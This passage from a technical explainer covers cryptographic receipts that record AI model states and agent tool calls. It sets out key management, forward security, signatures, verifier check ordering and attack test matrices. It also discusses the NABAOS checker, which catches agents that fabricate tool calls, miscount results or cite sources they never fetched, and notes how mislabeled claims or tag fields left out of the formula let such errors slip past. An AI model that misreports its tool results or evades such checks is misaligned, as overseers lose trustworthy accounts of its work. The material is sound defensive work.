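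Storing one tag per receipt is practical in most cases, since a run with 1,000 receipts needs only 32 KB of tags. The tags can safely be stored unencrypted as long as the verifier requires a closing record, because an adversary who cuts the trace short can't produce a closing record with the lower count. An aggregate tag is more useful for very long traces, or where an intruder might take over the recorder before it closes the run.

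## Managing the keys and deciding who can verify

Every protection described so far fails if the adversary gets the key. In the simplest arrangement, the recorder and all verifiers share one key for years. An adversary who copies that key can rewrite the whole history, and every verifier can forge receipts.

An intruder who copies the key today can change a state from two years ago by editing the record, then recomputing its tag and all the later tags in that run's chain. At the speed given earlier, a million tags take one to two seconds. The verifier will notice only if someone kept an old tag or checkpoint where the intruder couldn't change it.

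An adversary may be able to guess a weak key instead of stealing it. Anyone with one genuine receipt can test guesses on their own computer by computing the record's tag under each guess and comparing it with the real tag. If the key is an eight-digit number, trying all 100 million possibilities takes only a few minutes. The key should therefore be 256 bits from a good random number generator, which makes trying every key infeasible.

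### Disputes over a shared key

Suppose an auditor presents a receipt showing that z₂ was 12 at position 1 of run 7f3a90c2, and the company that operates the recorder presents one showing 4. A court obtains the key and finds both tags correct. An honest recorder tags only one record at each position, so at least one receipt is false. The auditor, the company and now the court all hold the key and can forge receipts, so the court can't tell from the tags whether the auditor forged the first receipt or the company forged the second.

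Dhekne included this case in the tests of Modelstamp. Someone with the shared key wrote false evidence, and it passed verification.

The recorder can limit the problem by sharing a different key with each verifier and computing one tag per key. With ten auditors, each record needs 320 bytes of tags. An auditor can then forge only the tag they check, so a record with ten valid tags came either from the recorder or from all ten auditors working together. A court could use that as evidence, but it would need the other auditors to cooperate and be independent of each other.

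Schneier and Kelsey's scheme lets an outsider check a log without holding the tagging key. The outsider recomputes the log's hash chain and sends the final hash and its tag to the trusted machine, which knows the starting key. If the tag is correct, the trusted machine returns decryption keys for the entries the outsider may read. The outsider can't forge anything but has to believe the trusted machine's answer, so the check doesn't help if the machine's owner is a party to the dispute.

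### Replacing the key after each record

Forward security is the property that stealing today's key does not allow anyone to forge records from before the theft. In Schneier and Kelsey's log, the recorder and the verifier start with the same key K₁, and the recorder does the following for each record j:

1. It computes the record's tag with the current key, Kⱼ.
2. It computes the next key, Kⱼ₊₁ = H("Increment Hash" ‖ Kⱼ).
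3. It overwrites Kⱼ with Kⱼ₊₁, so that no copy of the old key remains.

Someone who steals Kⱼ can hash it to get later keys but can't reverse the hash to get earlier ones. The verifier keeps K₁ somewhere safer and can recompute every key from it. Schneier and Kelsey also derive a separate encryption key from each Kⱼ, using a different label. Someone who receives the decryption key for one record can read that record but can't tag anything.

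*Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (Bellare and Yee, 2001; first version 1998) gives formal definitions and proofs. Its method uses a generator with a secret state. At each step, the generator produces a key and a new state, and the system erases the old ones. According to *EmLog* (Shepherd, Akram and Markantonakis, 2017), Bellare and Yee's log changes the key at regular intervals, so all records in one interval share a key.

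In Nitro, Zhao and colleagues also keep the secret state separate from the tagging key. If a software fault leaks only the tagging key, an attacker can't derive the next key from it. In Schneier and Kelsey's version, an attacker can, because the same key is used for tagging and for deriving the next key.

### A theft at record 500

Suppose a run will have 1,000 records, and an intruder copies the recorder's memory just after the recorder has tagged record 500 and replaced the key.

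| Arrangement | What the intruder finds | Records they can forge |
|---|---|---|
| One key for all runs | That key | Every record of every run |
| One independent key per run | The key for this run | Every record of this run |
| A new key every 200 records | The key for records 401 to 600 | 401 and later |
| A new key after every record | K₅₀₁ | 501 and later |
| A new key after every record, but K₂₀₀ is still in a backup | K₅₀₁ and K₂₀₀ | 200 and later |

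If the recorder replaces the key after every record, the intruder can still delete records 1 to 500 but can't replace them with altered versions that pass verification. Schneier and Kelsey note an exception: an intruder who arrives after the recorder has computed record 500's tag but before it has replaced the key gets K₅₀₀, so record 500 is no longer protected.

Records from 501 onward are unprotected even if the intruder leaves immediately and the recorder keeps working honestly, because the intruder can compute every later key by hashing the stolen one. To protect new records, the recorder needs a fresh random secret, delivered over a channel the intruder can't read.

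Stealing K₁ from the verifier is worse, because that key generates all the others. Forward security protects only against theft from the recorder. It also doesn't settle disputes, since the verifier can derive K₂₀₀ just as the recorder did.

The last row of the table shows why erasure matters. Zhao and colleagues assume that nobody can recover a variable after the system overwrites it. That is reasonable for a value in a processor's memory, but software can copy the key elsewhere. An operating system may move data from memory to disk when space runs short, a crash report may include the key, and a snapshot of a virtual machine saves everything in memory. A solid-state drive often writes new data to a different place and leaves the old data behind. The designer has to keep keys out of all these places.

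KennyLoggings computes about 3.2 MB of keys in advance to save time later. Zhao and colleagues regard this much secret data as a larger target for side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as timing. Nitro's secret state takes up 1.2 KB on a machine with 36 logical cores.

### Run keys, hardware and rotation

Checking a single record takes longer when the keys change. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (Yağız, Horasan and Yurttakal, 2026) lists this as a drawback of Schneier and Kelsey's design, in which the verifier must first derive all the earlier keys. The delay is small for receipts, since a million derivations take about 0.2 seconds at the hashing speed Dhekne measured.

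The recorder can shorten the sequence further by starting each run with its own key, derived from a master key:

K_run = HMAC_K_master("run key", run identifier)

The verifier can then go directly to the run in question. A stolen run key reveals nothing about the other run keys, but anyone who has the master key can derive them all. The master key therefore belongs in a separate device, such as a hardware security module, which computes with a key but never releases it.

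Storing the master key in a hardware module doesn't by itself give forward security. If the module derives a key for any run identifier it receives, an intruder can request keys for past runs without seeing the master key. To prevent this, the module should number the runs itself and refuse to derive a key for an earlier number. An intruder who controls the recorder can still request keys for new runs until the operator removes the intruder from the machine.

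Shepherd and colleagues use a trusted execution environment, an area of the processor that the ordinary operating system can't read. A root key in the device generates intermediate keys, each of which covers a fixed number of blocks of records. Each intermediate key generates block keys, and each block key generates a separate key for each record, which the system deletes after use. Someone who steals an intermediate key can forge only the blocks it covers, and the owner doesn't have to replace the root key, which the manufacturer may have built into the hardware.

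Shepherd and colleagues' system processed 430 to 625 records a second on a small ARM development board. At that rate, the 40,000 routing decisions in the earlier example would take 64 to 93 seconds. A server would be faster, but a designer should measure the delay before moving the whole recorder into protected hardware. Shepherd and colleagues also warn that programming errors can expose keys held inside that hardware.

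Operators should replace master keys from time to time to limit the damage if one is stolen. Each receipt then needs a key identifier. In Modelstamp, a verifier that has a list of trusted identifiers and their keys rejects evidence whose identifier is not on the list. It also rejects evidence with no identifier, because an adversary could otherwise avoid the check by removing the identifier.

The verifier has to keep retired keys for as long as it keeps the receipts. After a key is stolen, the verifier can't rely on the date in a record, because the thief can write any date. It can trust receipts under a stolen master key only if someone else held a copy or digest of them before the theft.

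### Digital signatures

*Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) used digital signatures to separate writing a log from verifying it. In the dispute over z₂, the court would need only the company's public key to check the auditor's receipt. If the signature was valid, the company could no longer say that the auditor invented the receipt.

The company could still say that someone stole its private key. An ordinary signing key has the same weakness as one long-lived HMAC key, because a thief can sign false records for any past date. The recorder can get forward security by making a new key pair for each run, signing the new public key with the old private key, and then erasing that private key.

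Signing every receipt takes more time and space than tagging it with an HMAC. Shepherd and colleagues instead group records into blocks and sign the joined HMAC tags of each block once. Someone without the HMAC keys can't tell whether a tag belongs to the record beside it, so a signature meant for outsiders should also cover a hash of each record.

A Merkle tree makes this practical for long runs. The recorder hashes every record, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains, and signs that hash. To show that a record belongs to the run, someone presents the record and the neighboring hashes on its path to the top. In Yağız and colleagues' tests with 10,000 records, such a proof had 14 hashes and averaged 1,006 bytes. With such a proof, the company could show a court one record and keep the other 9,999 private.

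Signature schemes designed specially for logs can be risky. Hartung broke LogFAS and the two schemes by Ma and Tsudik mentioned earlier. Shepherd and colleagues note that the attacks let an adversary recover secret keys and forge records.

Newer general-purpose schemes carry a similar risk. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview recovered working signing keys for two HAWK-256 test keys in a few hours on one server. HAWK was a candidate for standardization, and no deployed system used it. A recorder is safer signing a standard hash with a standard signature scheme, because many more people have tried to break both.

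### Releasing the key after the evidence

Keyed tags can also convince outsiders if nobody but the recorder has the key until the evidence is fixed:

1. Before the run, the recorder picks a random key for that run alone and publishes the key's hash under its own name.
2. It tags the receipts with the key.
3. When the run ends, it gives a digest of the complete package to an independent party, who notes the time.
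4. It releases the key.
5. Anyone can now check that the key matches the published hash, that the package matches the digest and that the tags are correct.

After step 4, anyone can compute valid tags, but they can't make a different package that matches the digest. The tags are still useful because they protect the records in storage until step 3 and link them to the recorder's published hash. Nobody must be able to derive the keys of later runs from this key, so the recorder can't continue one sequence of hashed keys from run to run.

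This method depends on the independent party dating the digest correctly. If they backdate a digest received after the key's release, anyone could have forged the package. Verification also has to wait until the run is over.

In the sealed evaluation of the transformer model, Belay committed the evidence before revealing the keys. Belay selected and sealed 128 pairs of runs before training, and opened them only after the model had passed the public tests. The model then ran on these pairs, which produced 256 packages with five receipts each.

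Making the commitment before the keys were available turned out to matter. The evaluation program had no label for a successful result of the answer-preserving intervention, which interrupted the scoring. Belay added the label and left the receipts, outputs and thresholds unchanged. The corrected program and an independent reconstruction then gave identical results. If the keys had been available before the commitment, a skeptic could have suspected that someone wrote new receipts to fit the corrected program. Even with that order, an outsider can rule this out only if someone other than Belay held the commitment.

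The table compares the methods. The two signature rows show an elliptic-curve scheme, which is the most compact common type, and ML-DSA, a newer standard that resists known quantum attacks.

| Method | Who can forge | Who can check | Size | Time to make |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared-key tag | The recorder and every verifier | Only holders of the key | 32 bytes | 1 to 2 microseconds |
| Elliptic-curve signature | Only the holder of the private key | Anyone | 64 bytes | Tens of microseconds |
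| ML-DSA signature | Only the holder of the private key | Anyone | 2,420 to 4,627 bytes | Tens to hundreds of microseconds |
| Tag with delayed key release | Only the recorder before the release, and nobody afterward if the digest is safe | Anyone, after the release | 32 bytes, plus two hashes per run | 1 to 2 microseconds |

For a run with 1,000 receipts, ML-DSA signatures on every receipt would take up at least 2.4 MB. Tagging each receipt and signing once at the end takes up about 35 KB and gives outsiders a signature they can check.

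### Records kept for many years

A large quantum computer could use Shor's algorithm, published in 1994, to calculate the private keys for RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, including ECDSA and Ed25519, from their public keys. An attacker could then sign false receipts and backdate them.

HMAC has no public key from which an attacker could derive the secret key. The best general quantum attack on it, Grover's search, would find a 256-bit key in about 2¹²⁸ steps instead of 2²⁵⁶, which is still out of reach. A 128-bit key would take about 2⁶⁴ steps. Most of these would have to run one after another, making the attack very slow, but a 256-bit key is still the safer choice because HMAC runs just as fast with it.

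NIST's planned withdrawal of its 2008 HMAC standard does not retire the algorithm. HS Today's *Federal Partnership for Interoperable Communications (FPIC) Releases the Transition to Advanced Encryption* reported in 2023 that NIST intended to issue guidance on replacing symmetric algorithms and hash functions when it could foresee a need, and advised users to follow its existing recommendations until then.

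On December 3, 2026, NIST announced that it would bring forward the retirement of public-key standards that a quantum computer could break, but it gave no dates, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*. An executive order earlier that year had already moved the deadline for US federal systems from 2035 to 2030, according to Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns*.

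The day before NIST's announcement, the US National Security Agency (NSA) said that discoveries by AI companies affect the security of encryption now in use. In a joint statement, the NSA and two other agencies said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The companies have not published the discoveries, which thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* attributes to OpenAI and Anthropic. It also reports that Google and Mozilla announced on December 3 that they would move away from P-256, a widely used elliptic curve. A designer who needs signatures to last should therefore not start with ECDSA on that curve.

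ML-DSA is the obvious replacement, but its security depends on the difficulty of lattice problems, the subject of papers that Anthropic published on November 30. In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) recounts that the cryptographers who reviewed the papers found that the new attack would need more computation than known attacks on ML-DSA, and advised continuing the transition. SLH-DSA, another NIST standard, relies only on hash functions. Its signatures take 7,856 to 49,856 bytes and are slow to make, which hardly matters if the recorder signs once per run. SLH-DSA is probably the more cautious choice for an archive meant to last decades.

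HMAC receipts can also be at risk if their keys are sent using public-key encryption. In Schneier and Kelsey's system, the logging machine encrypts its starting key, K₁, with the trusted machine's public key, using an algorithm such as RSA. An adversary who copies that message today and decrypts it in 15 years can use K₁ to forge the whole log. The parties should deliver the key by hand or use quantum-resistant encryption.

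Hardware security modules have a similar problem. They typically check a signature before installing new firmware, so an attacker who could forge that signature might install firmware that reveals the HMAC keys. The NSA warned that the algorithms in such hardware "may be difficult to update throughout a device's operational lifetime" (quoted in The Block, *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research*, 2026).

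NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) defines crypto agility as the ability to replace algorithms while keeping a system secure and running. For receipts, this means including the algorithm's name among the tagged fields and letting the verifier decide which algorithms it accepts. A new algorithm doesn't strengthen existing tags, so the archive can check each old package, hash it with a current algorithm and sign the result with a date. It has to do this while the old algorithm is still secure, because afterward a forged package would pass the same check.

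## Checking a package and testing the checker

The order of a verifier's checks determines how much unchecked data the software acts on and which fault it reports when a package fails. The order doesn't change which packages the verifier accepts, because a package must pass every check.

Suppose an auditor asks whether 7f3a90c2, the natural run of Belay's model, used z₂ = 4. The verifier takes these steps:

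1. It splits the package into records and tags according to one fixed format. It rejects leftover bytes and any tag that isn't exactly 32 bytes long.
2. It looks up the key in its own list, recomputes each tag from the stored bytes and compares the results. It then reads the fields from those same bytes, and rejects duplicate or unknown fields.
3. It compares the model's hash and the run identifier with the values the auditor expects.
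4. It checks freshness with a challenge, a counter or a list of used identifiers.
5. It checks that the positions are in order without gaps, and that the required events and the closing record are present.
6. It checks that z₃ = (5·z₂ + d) mod 16 and y = z₃ mod 8, taking d from the prompt in the opening record, and that y is the answer the user received.
7. It releases z₂ = 4 to whatever needs the value.

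The comparison in step 2 should always cover all 32 bytes. If the software stops at the first wrong byte, it takes slightly longer when more of the leading bytes are right. An adversary who can measure the difference could find a valid tag one byte at a time, with at most 256 × 32 = 8,192 different guesses instead of 2²⁵⁶.

Step 5 needs an explicit rule for an empty package. A program that checks each record for faults will find none if there are no records, so it may accept the package.

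### Using a value before checking it

Marlinspike (2011), in *The Cryptographic Doom Principle*, describes a receiver on an encrypted connection that decrypts a four-byte length and reads that many bytes before it checks the tag. An attacker puts a captured piece of encrypted text where the length should be, then sends one byte at a time until the receiver reports an error. The attacker can work out the decrypted length from the number of bytes sent, and so learns four bytes of the secret text. CodeAhoy's *Crypto 101* summarizes the principle as the rule that a system is doomed if it does anything before checking the tag.

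A receipt verifier must find the tag and choose the key before it can check a record, but it shouldn't act on the record's contents until it has checked them. It also has to use exactly the data it checked. *CVE-2025-25291* (2025), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes a flaw in ruby-saml, a library that lets people log in to several websites with one account. The library used two parsers that could build entirely different structures from the same signed document, so an attacker could bypass the login. A receipt verifier with two parsers could similarly check a record that contains z₂ = 4 and then read 12 from another part of the same bytes.

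The verifier should update its list of used run identifiers, or its run counter, only after a package has passed all the other checks. If it adds an identifier to the list as soon as it reads a package, an adversary can send a fake package labeled 7f3a90c2, and the verifier will later reject the genuine one as a replay. If it updates a counter that early, one fake package with the highest possible run number would block every later run.

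In Belay's system, z₂ determines a pattern in the wording of a generated report. If the generator used z₂ before the record passed its checks, a forged record with z₂ = 12 would produce a report with the pattern for 12. The verifier could reject the record afterward but couldn't withdraw the report, and anyone who later tested the wording would find a pattern that seemed to confirm the forged state. Belay therefore lets z₂ affect the text only after the checks succeed.

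### Exact and abstract receipts

An exact receipt identifies one state event in one run. An abstract receipt records only that a state had a certain value, such as z₂ = 12. Belay uses abstract receipts to select the wording because there are only 16 patterns, one for each value of z₂. Runs with the same value share a pattern, so the wording can support a claim about the value but not about a particular run.

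The table applies Belay's rules to two claims about z₂ = 12, the state in the altered run b81e04d7.

| Evidence submitted | Exact claim: run b81e04d7 used 12 | Abstract claim: the model used 12 | Does it fit a text with the pattern for 12? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid receipt for 12 from run b81e04d7 | Accept | Accept | Yes |
| Valid receipt for 12 from another run | Reject | Accept | Yes |
| Valid receipt for 4 | Reject | Reject | No |
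| No receipt where the rules require one | Abstain | Abstain | No conclusion |
| Invalid receipt | Reject | Reject | No conclusion |

The two claims get different verdicts only when a genuine receipt comes from another run, such as the one on the prompt (4, 4, 4, 1). That receipt shows the model used 12 at some point, but it isn't evidence about b81e04d7.

Abstract evidence is also easy to obtain. Of the 65,536 possible prompts, 4,096 lead to z₂ = 12, so anyone who can send prompts to the model can get a receipt for that value. An auditor investigating a disputed run should insist on an exact receipt.

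The verifier abstains when a receipt is missing because the absence doesn't show which state occurred. For example, a crash may have destroyed the record. When a receipt is invalid, the verifier rejects the evidence, but the claim may still be true because an adversary can damage a genuine receipt. An adversary can also turn a rejection into an abstention by deleting a forged receipt before anyone checks it. Software that relies on a state should therefore proceed only if the verifier accepts the evidence.

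Belay's table doesn't cover a package with one missing receipt and one invalid receipt. Rejecting it is safer, because otherwise an adversary could delete another record to make a failed forgery look like an accident.

In a tag chain, a missing record also prevents the verifier from checking the next one. Software that reports every mismatch as an invalid tag would mistake this loss for a forgery. The verifier should instead look for a gap in the positions and mark the record after the gap as impossible to check. That record's position is also unchecked, but an adversary who fakes a gap can only cause the verifier to mark the record this way.

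### When replay counts as an attack

Submitting an old receipt is an attack only if it makes a false claim look true.

| Claim | When an old receipt for z₂ = 12 is misleading | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| The model has used 12 | Never, if the receipt is valid for that model | Nothing to expose |
| Run b81e04d7 used 12 | When it comes from another run | The run identifier |
| Three different runs used 12 | When it comes from a run already counted | A comparison of the run identifiers |
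| The model used 12 after the auditor's request | When it is older than the request | The auditor's challenge |

Researchers who prove the security of protocols make a similar distinction. Wilson, Asplund and Johansson, in *Extending the Authentication Hierarchy with One-Way Agreement*, define two properties for cases where the verifier must know who sent the data but the sender needn't know who will check it. Adapted to receipts, with R for the recorder and n for the data, they are:

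- One-way non-injective agreement: if the verifier accepts n as coming from R, then R did produce n in some run.
- One-way injective agreement: the same holds, and no verifier accepts n a second time.

An abstract receipt corresponds to non-injective agreement, because a verifier can accept it any number of times. Exact receipts fit neither injective nor non-injective agreement as neatly. Two auditors can both be right to accept one exact receipt about a run. Repeated acceptance is harmful only if each acceptance has an effect, such as triggering a payment or adding one to a count of runs.

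Wilson and colleagues apply these properties to devices that report on their own condition. Non-injective agreement prevents tampering with the measurements, but preventing replay requires injective agreement. They also consider preplay, in which an adversary stores an honest report before compromising the device and submits it when the next request arrives. Using a new challenge for each check prevents preplay.

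They warn that a definition that is too weak misses feasible attacks, while one that is too strong can flag attacks that don't matter. An earlier formal analysis of a draft of TLS 1.3, the protocol that secures most web traffic, proved only non-injective agreement for the case where only the server identifies itself. Wilson and colleagues point out that this result neither rules out replay nor shows that it is possible.

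*MMLA*, a proposed learning architecture with a protected memory, had the same gap in one of its theorems. The original theorem covered only forged authentication and matching hashes, not the replay of an entire old entry with its own valid receipt. *MMLA* (2026) corrects this by also requiring the verifier to check the entry's place, version and freshness.

### Belay's attack suite

Belay tested the receipt system on 512 packages containing 2,560 receipts. It also ran 9,216 attacks using altered, replayed, reordered, mismatched or missing records. Every attack and every valid record produced the expected verdict.

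The result shows that the rules handle these manipulations and that the code follows the rules, but it does not measure the strength of HMAC. If Belay had shortened every tag to 32 bits and each attack had included one random guess at a tag, the chance that any of the 9,216 guesses was right would have been about 1 in 466,000. That much weaker system would almost certainly have passed too. The unsafe construction H(K ‖ M) would also have passed unless one of the attacks used length extension.

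The attacks also came from a fixed set of manipulations, so their large number doesn't mean the test covered many different weaknesses. For example, if the code failed to authenticate the format version and no attack changed that field, repeating the other attacks a million times wouldn't reveal the mistake.

### Valid controls and disabled checks

A verifier that rejected everything would pass a test of only forged packages. The tester therefore also needs valid packages as controls, including unusual ones.

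Trail of Bits' *We found cryptography bugs in the elliptic library using Wycheproof* (2025) shows why a checker needs testing. Elliptic provides digital signatures for JavaScript programs and has over 10 million downloads a week. Wycheproof is a public collection of test cases with known correct results. One bug it exposed let attackers turn a valid signature into a different one that the library also accepted for the same message. Another made the library reject valid signatures if the message's hash began with enough zeros, which happens about once in four billion messages. Random testing would probably have missed the second bug, but Wycheproof includes a message chosen to trigger it.

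Receipts can have a similar bug that is much easier to trigger. About one tag in 256 starts with a zero byte, and software that converts tags to numbers may drop that byte and then reject the tag.

Wycheproof also has test cases for HMAC. One case in the copy kept by BoringSSL, Google's cryptography library, tests a verifier for HMAC with SHA-512/256 using a tag made with SHA-512 and cut to 256 bits. The tag has the right length, but the two functions give different results, so the verifier must reject it.

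Disabling a check is a good way to find out whether the tests exercise it. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Actions with Receipts*, using receipts that link a statement in an AI agent's answer to its source and to the events of the run. They made 1,280 false combinations of genuine parts, such as a statement from one run with the events of another. The full verifier detected 1,275 of them and wrongly rejected 0.3% of valid cases. When they disabled one check at a time, detection of the attack that check targeted fell to between 1.6% and 6.3%. If detection had stayed high, either the attack would never have reached that check or another check would have caught it.

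Hu and colleagues also found that a shared run identifier wasn't enough to link a statement to its evidence. With separate records of the sources and the events, the verifier detected 18% of statements moved to the wrong place. Adding the same run identifier to both records raised this only to 23%. With receipts that tied each statement to its exact position in the agent's output, the verifier detected 99%.

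In another test, Hu and colleagues altered each of 16 valid receipts in ten different ways. The verifier rejected all 144 receipts with structural changes, such as a wrong hash or reordered events. It accepted the other 16, in which the statement shared enough words with its source but the source didn't support it. They expected this because the verifier compared words, not meanings. Including a known weakness in the tests, with acceptance as the expected result, keeps later users from assuming the verifier catches it.

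The verifier should also share no code with the recorder. If both used an encoder that mistakenly trimmed long event names, their tags would still match and the valid controls would pass despite the error. IETF's *Vaara Receipt* (2026), a draft format for receipts about AI systems' actions, comes with public test cases and separate checking programs that use none of the issuer's code.

### A reusable test matrix

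The matrix below uses the natural run (7f3a90c2, z₂ = 4, z₃ = 5) and the altered run (b81e04d7, z₂ = 12, z₃ = 13). Unless a row specifies another claim, the verifier checks exact evidence about the natural run.

| Type | Package submitted | Expected verdict | Deciding check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid control | Natural run, unchanged | Accept | All pass |
| Valid control | Altered run, for a claim about that run | Accept | All pass |
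| Valid control | Genuine package with a tag that starts with a zero byte | Accept | All pass |
| Valid control | Receipt for 12 from any run, for the abstract claim | Accept | All that apply pass |
| Single attack | One field changed, repeated for every field | Reject | Tag |
| Single attack | Tag empty or cut to one byte | Reject | Format |
| Single attack | Correct tag under a key the verifier doesn't trust | Reject | Key list |
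| Single attack | Altered run submitted as the natural run | Reject | Run identifier |
| Single attack | Old package submitted in reply to a new challenge | Reject | Freshness |
| Single attack | Records for z₂ and z₃ swapped | Reject | Tag chain or positions |
| Single attack | Record for z₃ missing | Abstain | Completeness |
| Single attack | No records at all | Abstain | Completeness |
| Combined attack | z₂ = 12 from the altered run, relabeled 7f3a90c2 and placed before the genuine z₃ = 5 | Reject | Tag |
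| Combined attack | States changed to 12 and 13, and every plain hash recomputed | Reject | Tag |
| Combined attack | z₂ changed and the record for z₃ missing | Reject | Tag |
| Combined attack | Two records at one position, both with valid tags | Reject | Order |
| Combined attack | Forged package labeled 7f3a90c2, followed by the genuine one | Reject, then accept | Tag, before the list of used identifiers changes |
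| Known limit | The recorder itself tags 12 and 13 when the model used 4 and 5 | Accept | None |

The attack with recomputed hashes is especially important for systems that use digests without a key, as Hu and colleagues do.

A tester should check both the verdict and the reason for it against what the test expects. If a test of the run identifier accidentally damages a tag, the verifier will reject the package without comparing the identifiers, and the test will appear to pass. The verifier built by Hu and colleagues returns a list of reason codes that distinguish, for example, a changed source from a changed sequence of events.

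Published results should also list the attacks that the tests exclude. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026), which describes receipts for an AI system's policy decisions, covers interrupted writes, duplicate records and conflicting uses of one request identifier. It excludes an adversary who restores an older valid copy of the log, or who replaces the code, keys, logs and verifier settings together.

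### The end-to-end evaluation

Belay also tested receipts in a complete system that carries evidence of z₂ into generated text. Once the verifier accepts z₂, the system uses the value of z₂ to make certain words in a short report slightly more likely. At 24 places in the report, the generator chooses from eight alternatives, such as "shows" and "states", and each value of z₂ favors four of them. The system writes eight reports for each run, which gives 192 choices.

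A detector compares the words with the 16 possible patterns. It reports a state only if that state's pattern scores higher than all the others and above a fixed threshold. Belay set the threshold at the highest score in 512 calibration cases with no pattern in the text. For similar text, Belay puts the combined chance of a false detection or of mistaking one state for another at no more than 2 in 513, or about 0.4%.

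Each evaluation used 128 pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair used the same prompt, but one was natural and the other had z₂ shifted by 8. A pair passed only if both runs followed the expected computation, all the receipts verified, and the detector found the correct state each time. The feed-forward model and the transformer each passed all 128 public pairs and all 128 sealed pairs. In the sealed evaluations, the detector never confused two states or found a state in text without a pattern. With no failures in 128 pairs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate for similar prompts is 2.3%.

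The missing label in the transformer's scoring program, described earlier, was a fault in the checker, not in the receipts. Running the checker on a valid control with a successful answer-preserving intervention would have exposed the omission before the sealed evaluation began.

The detector needs 192 word choices to recover one of 16 values, or four bits. Belay didn't test whether the pattern survives editing or paraphrasing, or what happens if someone copies the text. It notes that a separate authenticated record of the state is simpler and provides stronger evidence when a system can store one. The pattern is useful mainly when the text itself has to carry the evidence.

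## Applying receipts to an agent's tool calls

A tool call is easier to record than a state inside a neural network. When an AI agent needs information, its language model only writes a request, for example to search the user's email for messages from Alice. The runtime, which is the ordinary software around the model, performs the search and passes the result back. The runtime can therefore record the call it made and the result, and it can keep the key where the model can't read it.

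A model may misstate a tool call's result to the user or describe a call that never took place. The runtime has the real result, so it can compare the model's account against it. But a receipt for a tool call doesn't show whether the model relied on the result when it chose its next step.

### The NABAOS receipt

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) presents NABAOS, a system that makes this comparison before the user sees the answer. A zero-knowledge proof would instead show that a particular model computed a particular output. Such proofs take minutes per query, and a false statement would still pass if the model computed it correctly.

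Suppose the search finds three emails. The runtime writes a receipt with an identifier, the tool's name, SHA-256 hashes of the inputs and the raw output, the number of results, the time, the duration and an HMAC tag. It also extracts facts from the output, such as the sender "Alice" and the subject "Deadline update", using fixed rules for each tool. The whole process has six steps:

1. The user asks for messages from Alice.
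2. The runtime performs the search, then writes and stores the receipt.
3. The runtime gives the model the request, the raw output and the receipt's identifier, but not the key or the full receipt.
4. The model writes an answer and labels each factual claim with its type and the receipt that supports it.
5. A verification program looks up each receipt, checks its tag and tests the claim.
6. The user sees the answer with trust levels that range from "fully verified" to "ungrounded".

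Basu adapted the types of claim from Nyāya, a school of Indian philosophy that classifies sources of knowledge. These are the main ones:

| Type of claim | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Direct result | Alice sent you 3 emails | The count and facts match the receipt |
| Inference | Alice seems worried about the deadline | The receipt shows emails from Alice |
| Outside source | Reuters expects interest rates to rise | The runtime fetched a Reuters page |
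| Absence | No emails matched | The receipt's count is 0 |
| No evidence | You will probably hear from Alice soon | None, so the program flags the claim |

Some of these tests are weak. The test for inferences checks only that Alice's emails exist, not that they sound worried. The test for absence would accept "Alice sent no emails" after a search for "Alcie", because the count was 0. To detect that mistake, the program would also have to compare the search terms with the user's request.

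The check relies on the model to add the labels. About 92% of Claude's answers included them, compared with 88% of GPT-4's and 85% of those from open-weight models. The program treats an unlabeled answer as ungrounded, but it can still detect nonexistent receipts, wrong counts and false claims of absence. A model that labels its inferences as direct results can evade part of the check.

### What the tag and the comparison establish

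Suppose the model writes "Alice sent you 5 emails" and cites a genuine receipt that records three. The receipt's tag is valid, so a verifier can detect the error only by comparing the number in the claim with the number in the receipt.

| Question | What answers it |
|---|---|
| Did the runtime record this call, with this input and output? | The tag |
| Does the model's statement agree with the record? | The comparison |
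| Did the tool return correct information? | Neither |
| Does the model's conclusion follow from the result? | Neither |

Basu tested the comparison on 1,800 constructed scenarios in English, Hindi, Mandarin and Spanish. The answers were correct in 600 of them. For the other 1,200, Basu inserted an error into a correct answer, using each of six types of error in 200 scenarios. The table compares NABAOS with a method that asks the model twice and flags differences between the answers, and with a classifier trained on features of the answer.

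| Inserted error | NABAOS | Asking twice | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated tool call | 94.2% | 38% | 65% |
| False absence | 91.3% | 35% | 60% |
| Wrong fact | 89.1% | 41% | 68% |
| Wrong count | 87.6% | 52% | 71% |
| Inference presented as a direct result | 82.3% | 55% | 72% |
| Source that the agent never fetched | 78.4% | 48% | 58% |
| False alarms on correct answers | 4% | 12% | 10% |
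| Added time | 12 ms | 3 to 5 s | 50 ms |

These figures are approximate at best. Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91% for NABAOS, which is about the average across the four languages. But the average across the six types of error is only 87.2%, even though each type makes up an equal share of the same 1,200 scenarios. A single pass through 200 scenarios can't give 94.2%, because each scenario counts for half a percentage point.

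The scores provide little evidence about the HMAC, since none of the six errors involved a forged or altered receipt. A runtime that kept the same results in an ordinary table that the model couldn't access should have detected just as many. Looking up a receipt that doesn't exist is very unlikely to fail, so the 5.8% of fabricated calls that NABAOS missed were probably missed when the program extracted claims from the text.

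Basu acknowledges that inserted errors may also be easier to detect than the ones models make on their own. In the benchmark, 98.7% of claims marked "fully verified" were correct. Most of the others were wrong because of incorrect output from the tool.

If an agent calls tools outside the runtime's control, the runtime can't write receipts for those calls, so NABAOS fetches the cited web pages again and repeats calculations where it can. These checks add 200 to 500 milliseconds.

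### Fields that the tag leaves out

The printed formula for the tag is:

T = HMAC_K(identifier | tool name | input hash | output hash | timestamp)

Basu describes the tag as covering the receipt's fields in general, and writes that changing the result count would invalidate it. But the tag's formula omits the count, the extracted facts and the duration. If the software follows the formula, an adversary with access to the storage can change all three without invalidating the tag.

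| Change to the stored receipt | Is the tag still valid? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Count from 3 to 0 | Yes | "No emails matched" passes, and the true answer fails |
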